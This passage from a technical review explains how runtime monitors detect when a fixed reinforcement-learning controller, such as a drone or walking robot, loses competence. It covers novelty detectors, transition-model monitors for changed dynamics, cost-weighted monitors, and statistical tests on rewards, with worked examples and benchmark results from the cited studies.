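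Later benchmarks covered a wider range of faults and signals. Reviewing this work, Mittag and colleagues describe a move towards learned models of the dynamics and statistics over time, as well as a 2024 study that separated sensor faults from changes in the dynamics. But their own benchmark scores detection by whether a fault was present, regardless of whether it reduced the return.

### A perfect novelty detector would still miss errors

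Better novelty detectors would not close this gap. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and argues that a safety monitor should look for inputs outside that scope, which it calls "out-of-model-scope". Two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes, so they need different alarms, but an input's novelty label is the same for both.

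The experiment tested how well novelty could stand in for error. It paired each of three collections of small images with nine shifted sets. Three sets had new classes of object, three had altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three had images with small changes designed to fool the network. Two networks were tested on the resulting 27 shifted datasets. The experiment used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector, which rejects every shifted image and accepts every normal one.

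When the shifted images showed new classes, the network could not classify them correctly, so the perfect detector was right to reject them all. It still caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because by definition it accepts every normal image, including those the network gets wrong. On the other shifts, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

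For example, one of their networks was right on 93.7% of the original images and 55.2% of images made three times as bright. Out of 1,000 images of each kind, it would get 63 originals and 448 brightened images wrong. A perfect novelty detector would reject all 1,000 brightened images, which catches 88% of all the errors but also rejects 552 correct answers. At twice the normal brightness, the network is right on 80.4% of images, and the detector would reject all of those images too.

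These networks are image classifiers, and the percentages don't measure how often a controller would fail. But a novelty detector monitoring a controller can make the same two kinds of mistake, missing failures and raising false alarms.

Model scope is harder to define for a controller than for a classifier. If the correct label for each image stays the same, the image alone determines whether a fixed classifier gets it right. A controller's success also depends on what happens after it acts. The same reading from the same drone can be within the controller's scope in still air and outside it in a gale, so a list of safe observations can't define that scope. The closest equivalent is a set of environments in which the controller's expected return stays within the tolerance.

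### The case for novelty detection

Novelty detection has advantages over measuring performance directly. It needs no reward, which many robots cannot measure after training. It can also give a warning before anything goes wrong. For example, a drone's camera may show thick smoke several seconds before the drone flies into it, while the reward would fall only afterwards.

Input novelty also marks the limits of the evidence about a controller's performance. A thousand safe daylight flights are strong evidence that a drone's next daylight flight will be safe, but much weaker evidence about its first flight at night. The drone may fly well in the dark, but its record gives little reason to expect it. An operator who would rather land than risk a failure can reasonably treat novelty as a reason for caution.

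Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the benefits and costs of this caution on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned approach. A novelty monitor checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training images. The third compared the network's internal features with those it had produced when it was right. On 2,212 simulated images, the results as shares of all images were:

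| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught almost half. But they also rejected correct outputs on nearly a third of the images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

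The novelty monitor was far more useful on damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, while the feature monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that the feature monitor depends on the network, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. In the thickest fog, however, the novelty monitor also rejected nearly all of the images that the network got right, which were about 71% of the total.

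Recent work increasingly treats these as separate goals. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) recommend scoring monitors by the errors they catch, but still testing them on each type of unfamiliar input found likely in a safety analysis. Dario and colleagues go further and reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that examine only the inputs. They class anything that reads the network's features or outputs as a model-scope monitor. By that rule, policy entropy and Zhang and colleagues' distance are model-scope monitors, although their designers tested them as novelty detectors.

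Researchers still use the term "semantic shift" inconsistently. Li and colleagues use it for new classes of object, while Ferreira and colleagues use it for familiar objects in odd forms or settings, such as an overturned truck. In reinforcement learning, Hodge and colleagues use it for changed dynamics, such as a new level of tyre friction. To detect changed dynamics, they suggest a separate monitor that compares the system's observed behaviour with the behaviour it learned.

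## Detecting that the dynamics have changed

A monitor for changed dynamics compares an action's effect with the effect the same action used to have. This requires a transition model, which is trained to predict the next observation from the current observation and the action. The drone's weak motor produces ordinary readings but less thrust than commanded, and a transition model can reveal the difference.

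### Predict, compare, accumulate

Most of these monitors share one procedure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) sets it out as an algorithm. Engineers run the finished controller in normal conditions and record every observation, action and next observation. They train the transition model on part of the record and use its errors on the rest to set a threshold. In deployment, the monitor predicts the result of each action, compares the prediction with the next observation, and raises an alarm if the error exceeds the threshold. Haider and colleagues judge every transition separately, but many designs first accumulate the errors, often with CUSUM.

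Suppose the drone is climbing at 0.100 m/s, and the controller commands a thrust that should push it upwards at 12.0 m/s². Gravity subtracts 9.8 m/s², so over 0.02 seconds the model predicts a gain of 2.2 × 0.02 = 0.044 m/s and a new speed of 0.144 m/s. But the motors have lost 5% of their thrust, so the actual push is 11.4 m/s², the gain is 0.032 m/s, and the new speed is 0.132 m/s. If the model's errors in normal flight have a standard deviation of 0.010 m/s, the shortfall of 0.012 m/s is 1.2 standard deviations. Chance produces a shortfall at least that large in about one step in nine.

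CUSUM adds up the shortfalls in units of one standard deviation, subtracting a slack of 0.5 at each step. If the same shortfall recurs, the total grows by 0.7 per step and passes a threshold of 5 at the eighth step, after 0.16 seconds. On a healthy drone with independent, normally distributed errors, this threshold would give a false alarm about every 930 steps, or 19 seconds. Raising the threshold increases the delay proportionally but increases the time between false alarms exponentially. Doubling it to 10, for example, lengthens the delay to 15 steps and the average time to a false alarm to about three quarters of an hour.

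Accumulating evidence over many steps matters even more when the dynamics involve chance. On each step that starts on track, the warehouse robot slips off with probability 0.10 on the wet floor, compared with 0.01 on the dry floor, so 90% of these steps still end on track on the wet floor. For any rule a monitor applies to a single such step, the probability of an alarm is at most 0.09 higher on the wet floor than on the dry one.

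A large error is also ambiguous because it may come from an abnormal transition or from one that was always hard to predict (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, when a lander's leg touches the ground, a tiny difference in angle can determine which way the craft tips.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

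One remedy is to predict a distribution of next observations instead of a single one. Danesh and Fern used an implicit quantile network that is recurrent, meaning it has an internal memory of earlier observations. The network also receives a number τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the value that a sensor's next reading should stay below with probability τ, so random values of τ give random samples of the next reading. The monitor takes eight samples from each of five networks and scores the actual reading by its average distance from them.

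The same networks can predict further ahead if each sampled observation is fed back in as though it had happened. Danesh and Fern tried horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps and found similar results overall. A slowly drifting sensor was easier to detect at the longer horizons, because the sensor drifts very little in one step, but a sensor stuck at zero was easier to detect at one step. The drawback of a long horizon is the delay, since a prediction made 20 steps ahead can't be checked until those steps have passed.

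Memory improved detection considerably. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, the full design, which combines five networks with memory, had a one-step AUROC of 0.890. A version that received a window of past observations but had no memory scored 0.783. A single network with memory scored 0.815, so combining five also helped.

Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), has no memory but takes the action as input. Each of its five networks outputs a mean and a variance for every sensor. The detector draws 200 samples from each network and computes the squared error of each of the 1,000 samples.

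These errors can be combined by taking their average or their minimum. If a gust can push the drone left or right, the average distance from the samples is high whichever happens, because half the samples lie on the wrong side. The smallest distance, which Mittag and colleagues use when they run PEDM, stays low in both cases. But with 1,000 samples, one may also lie near an abnormal result by chance, which would make the smallest distance low there too.

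### Costlier changes that were harder to detect

Danesh and Fern tested the quantile network, a variant of it, an ordinary recurrent network and a random forest as transition models on seven simulated tasks. They introduced four sensor faults (noise, slow drift, a wrong scale factor and readings stuck at zero) and four changes to the dynamics (wind from either side, altered gravity and altered parts, such as a weaker engine). Each task had 10,000 normal runs for training and 1,000 test runs for each change. The change began at a random moment in each test run.

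The table gives the controller's average return in normal conditions and the range of its average returns over the four changes in each group. The AUROC is for one-step prediction, averaged over the four models. All Acrobot returns are negative, and more negative returns are worse.

| Task | Normal return | Return, sensor faults | Return, changed dynamics | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics |
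|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −79 | −99 to −91 | −114 to −107 | 0.948 | 0.832 |
| CartPole | 500 | 424 to 448 | 405 to 412 | 0.928 | 0.808 |
| LunarLander | 214 | 124 to 186 | 81 to 118 | 0.922 | 0.799 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,172 to 2,195 | 1,955 to 2,051 | 0.958 | 0.772 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,821 | 2,002 to 2,151 | 1,947 to 2,037 | 0.935 | 0.805 |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,777 to 1,951 | 1,474 to 1,597 | 0.948 | 0.787 |
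| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,665 to 1,732 | 1,372 to 1,513 | 0.926 | 0.805 |

In all seven tasks, changed dynamics reduced return more on average than sensor faults did and were harder to detect. A likely reason is that a sensor fault often makes a reading jump at once, while a change in the physics alters each step slightly and the effects add up over many steps. In HalfCheetah, for example, when Danesh and Fern raised gravity by at most 7%, the average return fell from 2,821 to 2,037.

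At these false-alarm rates, the short detection delays (5 to 7 steps for sensor faults and 5 to 8 for changed dynamics) are weak evidence that the monitors detect changes quickly. In Hopper, the monitors sounded an alarm on 14% of normal steps. If such alarms came independently, the first one after any given moment would arrive after 7.1 steps on average, close to the measured delay of 6.75 steps for changed dynamics.

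Danesh and Fern left out changes that caused an immediate crash because these are trivial to detect, and the benchmark was meant to test warnings that come before a disaster. The results therefore apply to moderate faults. They also don't show how the monitors respond to harmless changes, because all 56 combinations of task and change lowered the average return, by between 10% and 62%.

### Statistics over a window

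Some faults leave each transition looking plausible on its own. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which repeatedly causes the same error instead of random misreadings. They built tests in which the observations are noisy from the start. At a random moment, each noise value begins to resemble the ones before it, but the noise gets no larger.

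In the simplest test, where the observation consists only of noise, PEDM had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, reached 0.89 when each noise value resembled the one before and 0.83 when it resembled the one two steps back. DEXTER has no transition model. From each sensor's last ten readings, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that keep splitting the data until each point is separated from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits, so they get higher scores.

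DEXTER did much worse on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, when the correlated noise disturbed the arm's true state instead of its readings. Its AUROC then ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, and PEDM's was at most 0.55.

Computing hundreds of statistics at every step is slow, and most of them may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but cut the statistics to two per sensor. One is the average of the window, and the other measures how similar the last reading is to the earlier ones,

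s · exp(−Σ (last reading − earlier reading)² / σ²),

where s and σ are constants. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 6 of 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, with one tie, and in 10 of 12 with correlated noise in the state.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why this works. The reason isn't obvious, because neither statistic depends on the order of the earlier readings, but correlation between successive readings does affect both. For independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.95, the average's standard deviation rises to 0.92, so extreme averages become much more common. The ten readings also lie closer together, which raises the similarity. A practical drawback of DEEDEE is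 that σ needs tuning on extra episodes for each task.

### When a low score is the right result

Haider and colleagues also built tests with minor and severe versions of the same change, such as a constant added to every action or a different body mass. The minor versions cost the controller between 0% and 1% of its reward, and Haider and colleagues say that nobody should expect an alarm for them. Nasvytis and colleagues reused five of these changes in CartPole and Reacher, but counted detection of the minor versions as a success. Averaged over the ten pairs, their results were:

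| Detector | AUROC, minor changes | AUROC, severe changes |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| DEXTER | 0.74 | 0.65 |

DEXTER detects minor changes better than PEDM, which matters if the goal is to detect any change. An operator who cares about performance would prefer PEDM's lower score on these changes, because DEXTER's 0.74 mostly reflects unnecessary alarms. In nine of the ten pairs, DEXTER separated the minor version from normal operation better than it separated the severe version. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness on severe changes to the window it has to fill, and suggest combining the two detectors.

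DEEDEE's results hardly depended on how harmful a change was. In seven of ten pairs of minor and severe changes in Reacher and Pusher (a task in which an arm pushes an object), its AUROC was the same for both versions to two decimal places. On most of the severe Reacher changes, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95.

PEDM's high AUROC scores did not always lead to prompt alarms. When Nasvytis and colleagues combined it with CUSUM, it detected the severe CartPole changes within three steps on average. It nearly always missed four of the five severe Reacher changes, with average detection times above 190 steps in episodes of about 200. For three of those four, its AUROC was at least 0.95, so it had ranked the abnormal steps correctly, but the accumulated total rarely reached the threshold.

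### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers have 999 errors from normal transitions and use the 990th smallest as the threshold. If the next transition is also normal, and every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely, the new error exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1%. This bound holds even if the transition model is poor. But successive steps of one flight resemble each other, so they do not strictly meet the ordering condition. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, since the calibration uses no abnormal transitions.

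Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, promise to detect at least a fraction 1 − δ of abnormal transitions. Their monitor uses five conditional variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state from the current one. It raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold set using normal transitions alone. For δ = 0.05, only 5% of normal errors fall below the threshold.

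Such a threshold can achieve 95% detection only if abnormal errors are at least as large as normal ones, which normal data cannot establish. It also causes many false alarms. Each network's error is below the threshold on 5% of normal transitions on average, so at least one of the five errors is below it on at most 25% of them. The other 75% or more set off the alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce it.

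Better networks would not solve the problem. For the warehouse robot, any single-step monitor that flagged 95% of on-track steps on the wet floor would also flag at least 86% of on-track steps on the dry floor.

The monitor compares well with PEDM and DEXTER. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM and 0.657 to 0.706 for DEXTER. However, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these figures do not show whether the guarantee holds.

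### Simple models with careful calibration

Recent results suggest that the choice of transition model matters less than how the monitor uses the model's prediction errors. Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905, while a single ordinary network that predicts one next state reached 0.911. A detector based on disagreement among several networks, which does not use the state that actually follows, scored 0.864.

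Mittag and colleagues' own detector reached an AUROC of 0.958. It uses one network to predict the next state from the present one and another to predict the present state from the next, and flags unusual differences in how well the two fit. A version without the second network had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so they recommend that version.

Much of the gain came from how the monitor processes the errors. It compares each error with the normal error at that point in the episode, because landing is harder to predict than cruising, and then averages over 20 steps. For medium-severity faults, the averaging raised AUROC by 0.040 and the comparison raised it by 0.009. The two-network version took about 2 microseconds per transition. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the task, which is sometimes too slow for a drone that acts every 20 milliseconds.

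These averages overstate how well all the detectors monitor dynamics, because three of the four types of fault they cover altered the recorded readings after a run had finished. When Mittag and colleagues exaggerated the motion of the LunarLander craft during live runs, no detector had an AUROC above 0.805. When the exaggeration grew gradually, the best AUROC was 0.729, achieved by PEDM. PEDM also did best on live changes to the dynamics in Mittag and colleagues' earlier benchmark, though with a delay in detection.

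### Changed dynamics without a loss of competence

Even a perfect detector of changed dynamics would raise alarms over changes that don't hurt the controller's performance. The RAPTOR controller flew well with four mismatched propellers, but a transition model trained on flights with matching propellers would make large prediction errors on that drone at every step. The better a controller copes with changes, the more of the detector's alarms are unnecessary.

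Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) make the same point about safety in *Can you trust your Agent?*, arguing that a monitor should not intervene when the environment has changed slightly and the controller can still do its job. In their experiments, harmless unfamiliar events were difficult to distinguish from potentially unsafe ones.

The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to lost performance because performance depends on the value of the next state, as the return-difference identity shows. If the drone only has to hold its position, turning 20 degrees further than predicted may be a large error that does no harm. An error of a few centimetres in height may be serious near the ground.

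### How feedback can hide a fault

Feedback can also prevent a fault from showing in the states at all. Suppose the drone's controller adds up past height errors and keeps raising the thrust command until the drone returns to its target height. Control engineers call this integral action, and a learned controller with memory can learn to do something similar. If a healthy drone hovers at 50% of full thrust and its motors lose a fraction f of their power, the command needed to hover rises to 50% / (1 − f).

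| Thrust lost | Command needed to hover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | On target |
| 20% | 62.5% | On target |
| 40% | 83.3% | On target |
| 50% | 100% | On target, with no reserve |
| 60% | 125% | Sinks |

Up to a loss of 50%, the drone settles exactly where it should, and its position and velocity look normal. Only the control effort rises. Beyond that, the actuator saturates, meaning the command cannot go any higher. At a loss of 60%, full thrust supports only 80% of the drone's weight, so it accelerates downwards at about 2 m/s² and falls a metre in the first second.

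A monitor that receives only positions and velocities may miss the fault until that point. This could happen with DEXTER, DEEDEE, Danesh and Fern's networks and Prashant and colleagues' autoencoders, none of which take the action as a separate input. A transition model that receives the command can detect the fault much earlier. At a 40% loss, the command of 83.3% would normally accelerate the drone upwards at 6.5 m/s², adding 0.13 m/s in one step, but the actual gain is zero. With the error size assumed earlier, the discrepancy is 13 standard deviations.

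That depends on the monitor receiving the commanded thrust rather than the thrust actually produced. If it received the actual thrust, the old physics would predict the motion correctly and the error would vanish. In Mittag and colleagues' stuck-actuator test, the logs likewise contain only the action the controller commanded, as ordinary logs often do, while the simulator carries out a different one.

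In their tests, however, adding the action to the model's inputs raised AUROC by only 0.010. They explain that their controllers were almost deterministic, so the action could already be predicted from the state. The action matters most when the controller has memory. A controller without memory can raise its thrust only when its observations change, so the drone would have to hover lower and the fault would appear in its position.

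Whether a hidden fault counts as a loss of competence depends on the conditions over which the operator averages. In still air, the drone with 40% less thrust performs as well as before. In a gust that demands a quarter more thrust than usual, it would need a command of 104%, so it would sink, while a healthy drone would need only 62.5%. If such gusts are part of normal operation, expected return has already fallen even though calm flights look normal, and an alarm about the dynamics may be the only warning before the first gust.

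### Weighting errors by their effect on the task

A monitor can avoid some unnecessary alarms by measuring how much a wrong prediction matters. Farid, Veer and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. These cars predict how other road users will move before planning their own route. Suppose the car expects a vehicle in the next lane to go straight. The prediction is equally wrong whether that vehicle swerves into the car's lane or turns away, but the swerve is dangerous, while turning away leaves the car more room.

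The car's planner already has a cost function, which penalizes coming close to other vehicles, among other things. The monitor samples M futures from the prediction network and computes the cost of each. Once the predicted time arrives, it computes the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if that cost is at least as high as nearly all the predicted ones. A surprising but harmless event doesn't raise an alarm because the cost stays low.

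This rule makes it easy to calculate an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Suppose an anomaly is an actual cost in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the monitor raises the alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as all of 59 samples. A false alarm then requires all 59 samples to fall outside the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The corresponding limit on missed anomalies is useless, because in Farid and colleagues' analysis the two limits always add up to 100%. They regard this as a weakness of the proof and not of the monitor, which had low rates of both errors in tests.

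For those tests, they labelled 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving by hand, according to whether a wrong prediction had mattered. The AUROC was 0.946 for the cost-based monitor and 0.693 for one that raised an alarm whenever the other vehicle's movement was improbable. On collision-free recordings of human drivers, the improbability monitor flagged 58.5% of the stretches, while the cost-based one flagged 5.4% to 6.4%, depending on its settings.

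Only 3.5% of the hand-labelled stretches contained a prediction error that mattered. At its best threshold, the cost-based monitor caught 92% of those stretches and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the rest, so roughly seven in ten alarms were false. When Farid and colleagues set the threshold to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies, the monitor missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled by hand. They attribute much of this to a mismatch between the statistical definition of an anomaly and human judgement of what matters.

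The monitor also compares the outcome with the prediction, so it reacts only to outcomes that are worse than predicted. If the network correctly predicts that another vehicle will cut in, the cost is high but no alarm sounds. This is reasonable when the prediction goes to a planner, which can still brake. A monitor for a controller with fixed weights also needs to detect declines in performance that were correctly predicted.

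The same idea could apply to such a controller if its value function replaced the planner's cost, so that an error would count only if it led to a less valuable state. But the designers would need a good estimate of value, or at least a cost that the machine can compute while it runs. With such a cost, they could also test directly whether it has risen. Farid and colleagues included two such tests, adapted from Greenberg and Mannor's work on falling rewards. The tests reached AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.932, close to the 0.946 of Farid and colleagues' own monitor.

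## Testing rewards and outcomes for a decline

If a machine can compute its reward or cost while it runs, a monitor can test directly whether performance has fallen. The monitor raises no alarm over repainted walls or mismatched propellers if the task still goes well, but it does raise one if wind that no sensor measures spoils the task. The simplest test averages recent rewards and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. In practice, this test often has little power to detect a decline, and its false-alarm rate is easy to get wrong.

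### Why the average reward is hard to monitor

Suppose a monitor averages 100 rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the rewards are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a threshold 0.16 below normal gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If every pair of rewards has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.71, and the same threshold gives a false alarm 41% of the time. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, Greenberg and Mannor found that the correlation between two rewards depends on when in the episode they occur as well as on the gap between them. Corrections that assume the correlation depends only on the gap therefore don't fit these rewards.

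The variance of the reward changes over an episode too. In Pendulum, where a motor has to keep a rod upright, the variance is about 100,000 times as high at some steps as at others, probably because the reward swings widely while the rod is rising and hardly changes once it balances. In a plain average, noise from the high-variance steps hides changes in the steady ones.

Finally, false alarms accumulate when a monitor tests repeatedly. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, using two window lengths each time, for a total of 4,000 tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a permitted rate of 5%, the monitor would raise an alarm only when rewards were about 4.2 standard deviations below normal, instead of 1.6 for a single test. This is stricter than necessary, because successive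 windows overlap and share most of their data.

### Giving steady rewards more weight

Greenberg and Mannor start from reference episodes recorded while the fixed controller runs in normal conditions. They assume that the episodes are independent and identically distributed, but don't assume this of the steps within an episode. From the recordings they estimate μ, the average reward at each step, and Σ, the covariance matrix of the rewards across steps. For an episode of 1,000 steps, Σ has about 500,000 distinct entries, so in HalfCheetah they first average the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which leaves 40 numbers per episode and 820 distinct entries in Σ.

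The monitor then computes the weighted sum

1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where X is the column of observed rewards and 1 is a column of ones. If the rewards are independent, each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance, so noisy steps count for little. If they are correlated, the inverse matrix also allows for rewards that partly repeat each other. The alarm sounds when the sum falls below a threshold.

The same formula works for any stretch of time. Rewards from different episodes are uncorrelated, so the matrix for several episodes consists of copies of the single-episode matrix along its diagonal. For an unfinished episode, the monitor uses only the part of the matrix that covers the steps so far, so it can raise an alarm mid-episode.

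Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is optimal if the rewards are jointly normal and the change lowers every expected reward by the same amount without altering the covariances. In that case, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the decline, whatever its size.

A two-step episode shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the two rewards are independent, with variances of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both expected rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2 on average, but its standard deviation is √101, or about 10, so the fault shifts it by only 0.2 standard deviations in one episode. The weighted sum, which is the first reward plus a hundredth of the second, falls by 1.01 on average and has a standard deviation of √1.01, so the fault shifts it by about 1.0 standard deviations.

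The shift is 5.05 times as large with the weights. Since it grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the plain sum needs 5.05² = 25.5 times as many episodes to provide the same evidence. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, the plain sum needs 217 episodes and the weighted sum needs 9. For episodes of T steps, the general formula for this gain is

G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / T²,

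which here is 1.01 × 101 / 4 = 25.5. The gain is never below 1, and it equals 1 if all the rewards are independent and equally variable. Greenberg and Mannor show that it also holds for rewards that are not normally distributed, provided that the monitor uses many episodes.

The example also explains why, under some changes in HalfCheetah, the standard tests detected the decline more often from the first 100 steps than from ten complete episodes. The later parts of a HalfCheetah episode are noisier. In the two-step episode, the first reward alone shifts by 1.0 standard deviations, and adding the second reward without a weight reduces the shift to 0.2.

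Many faults lower the reward only in certain parts of an episode. Greenberg and Mannor derive a test for this partial degradation. It subtracts μ from the observed rewards, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, and adds up the values for each step across episodes. The test statistic is the sum of the lowest 90% of these totals, though the percentage is adjustable. For small declines, this test is close to the best possible.

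### Setting the threshold by resampling episodes

The threshold has to account for thousands of overlapping tests on correlated data. Greenberg and Mannor set it with a bootstrap, which simulates new data by drawing repeatedly from recorded data. They draw whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within each episode.

For HalfCheetah, the program draws 100 reference episodes at random, with repeats allowed, and joins them into one long run. The first 50 fill the longer window. Over the other 50, the program performs every test the monitor would and converts each result into a p-value, here the share of simulated healthy stretches with a result at least as low. It records the smallest p-value of the run, then repeats the procedure many times. The threshold is the value that 5% of these minima fall below, so 5% of the simulated healthy runs would set off an alarm.

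This takes about half an hour per task and test statistic on one processor core, and engineers need to do it only once, before deployment. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and 3,000 gave practically the same results as 10,000.

A threshold set this way is reliable only if the reference episodes cover the conditions the operator expects. If engineers recorded them all on calm days, a drone's monitor will report a decline on an ordinary breezy day.

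### Results in three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor tested the method in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person that has to walk without falling. They recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes per task. Then they changed the control cost, the physics or the machine's body, and ran each altered version 100 times, for 30 or 50 episodes each time. They compared their tests with the plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which detects a change in the average rewards in either direction. All the tests used thresholds from the bootstrap, and their false-alarm rates on unaltered episodes were close to the intended 5%.

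The new tests detected the decline in every run, usually within a few episodes, when the control cost rose in any of the three tasks or random noise disturbed the motor in Pendulum. The standard tests had very poor detection rates. In Pendulum, the plain average missed the decline even when the control cost was three times its normal level.

Using a five-episode window and a 50-episode window together also helped. In HalfCheetah, a 30% rise in control cost was quickly detectable in the shorter window, but a 10% rise became noticeable only over 50 episodes.

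The weighted test is particularly well suited to detecting a higher control cost, which lowers the reward fairly evenly over the episode, as the optimality proof assumes. In Greenberg and Mannor's recordings, other changes lower the reward mostly in certain parts of the episode.

The test also compares "no decline" with "some decline", without any tolerance, so with enough data it will detect a drop too small to matter to any operator. Greenberg and Mannor leave adding a tolerance to future work. One simple option would be to subtract the tolerated decline from the reference rewards before running the bootstrap.

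### When the weighted sum and the return disagree

The weighted sum falls when the return falls, provided that all the rewards drop together. If some rise and others fall, the two can move in opposite directions. In the two-step episode with variances of 1 and 100:

| Change in first reward | Change in second reward | Change in return | Change in weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.01 |
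| −1 | +10 | +9 | −0.90 |
| +1 | −10 | −9 | +0.90 |

The weighted test will eventually raise an alarm in the middle row, even though the controller does better overall there. It raises no alarm in the last row, where the controller does much worse.

When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in Pendulum, the rewards fell at some heavily weighted steps, and the tests raised an alarm even where the average reward had risen. They regard this as an advantage, since the alarm can reveal a slight change in the environment before the change grows and causes damage. But if competence means expected return, an alarm raised when the average reward has risen is a false alarm.

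A longer pole had the opposite effect. Some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the weighted sum did not reveal the decline. The test for partial degradation works better when changes are uneven, as it did in HalfCheetah when gravity increased, but the differences between the weights in Pendulum were too extreme for it to work.

Greenberg and Mannor's solution is a mixed test that runs the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial-degradation test together under one bootstrap threshold. It worked on every change they tried, including a longer pole, and never did much worse than the best of the three. Because Hotelling's test responds to changes in either direction, the mixed test can also raise an alarm when performance improves. An operator who cares only about return could leave out Hotelling's test but should keep the plain average, the only one of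 the three that measures return itself.

### A limit on cost from training

Reference episodes are one way to establish the normal level of performance. For robot learning, Farid and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the expected cost during training, then test whether the costs after deployment exceed it. Each episode's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the robot must be able to measure it when the episode ends.

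The average cost in the training environments is usually too optimistic, because the program has fitted the controller to those very environments. Farid and colleagues correct for this with PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They begin with a probability distribution over the adjustable numbers in the controller, chosen before the program sees the training environments. Training produces a new distribution, from which they draw one controller to deploy. With probability at least 1 − α, the expected cost of that controller is at most

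average training cost + √[(D + ln(2√m / (α/2)³)) / (2m)].

Here m is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training moved the distribution (0 if it didn't move). More training environments tighten the limit, and a larger D loosens it. With 10,000 environments and α = 0.01, the added margin is at least 0.033.

After deployment, the robot runs in n new environments and the monitor averages the costs. Let τ be the amount by which this average exceeds the limit, or 0 if it doesn't. The p-value is the probability of an average cost at least as high as the observed one if the expected cost has not risen. Farid and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, to show that the p-value is at most

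exp(−2nτ²).

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and a failed attempt counts as a loss of 1. Four failures in four attempts give τ = 0.9 and a p-value of at most exp(−6.48), or 0.0015. A moderate decline takes far more attempts to establish, and the table shows how many are needed to bring the p-value down to 0.05.

| Observed average cost | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 17 |
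| 0.30 | 38 |
| 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.15 | 600 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, an observed failure rate of 20% becomes significant only after about 150 attempts, partly because the inequality allows for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. If every attempt simply succeeds or fails, the test can use exact binomial probabilities instead, and about 40 attempts are enough.

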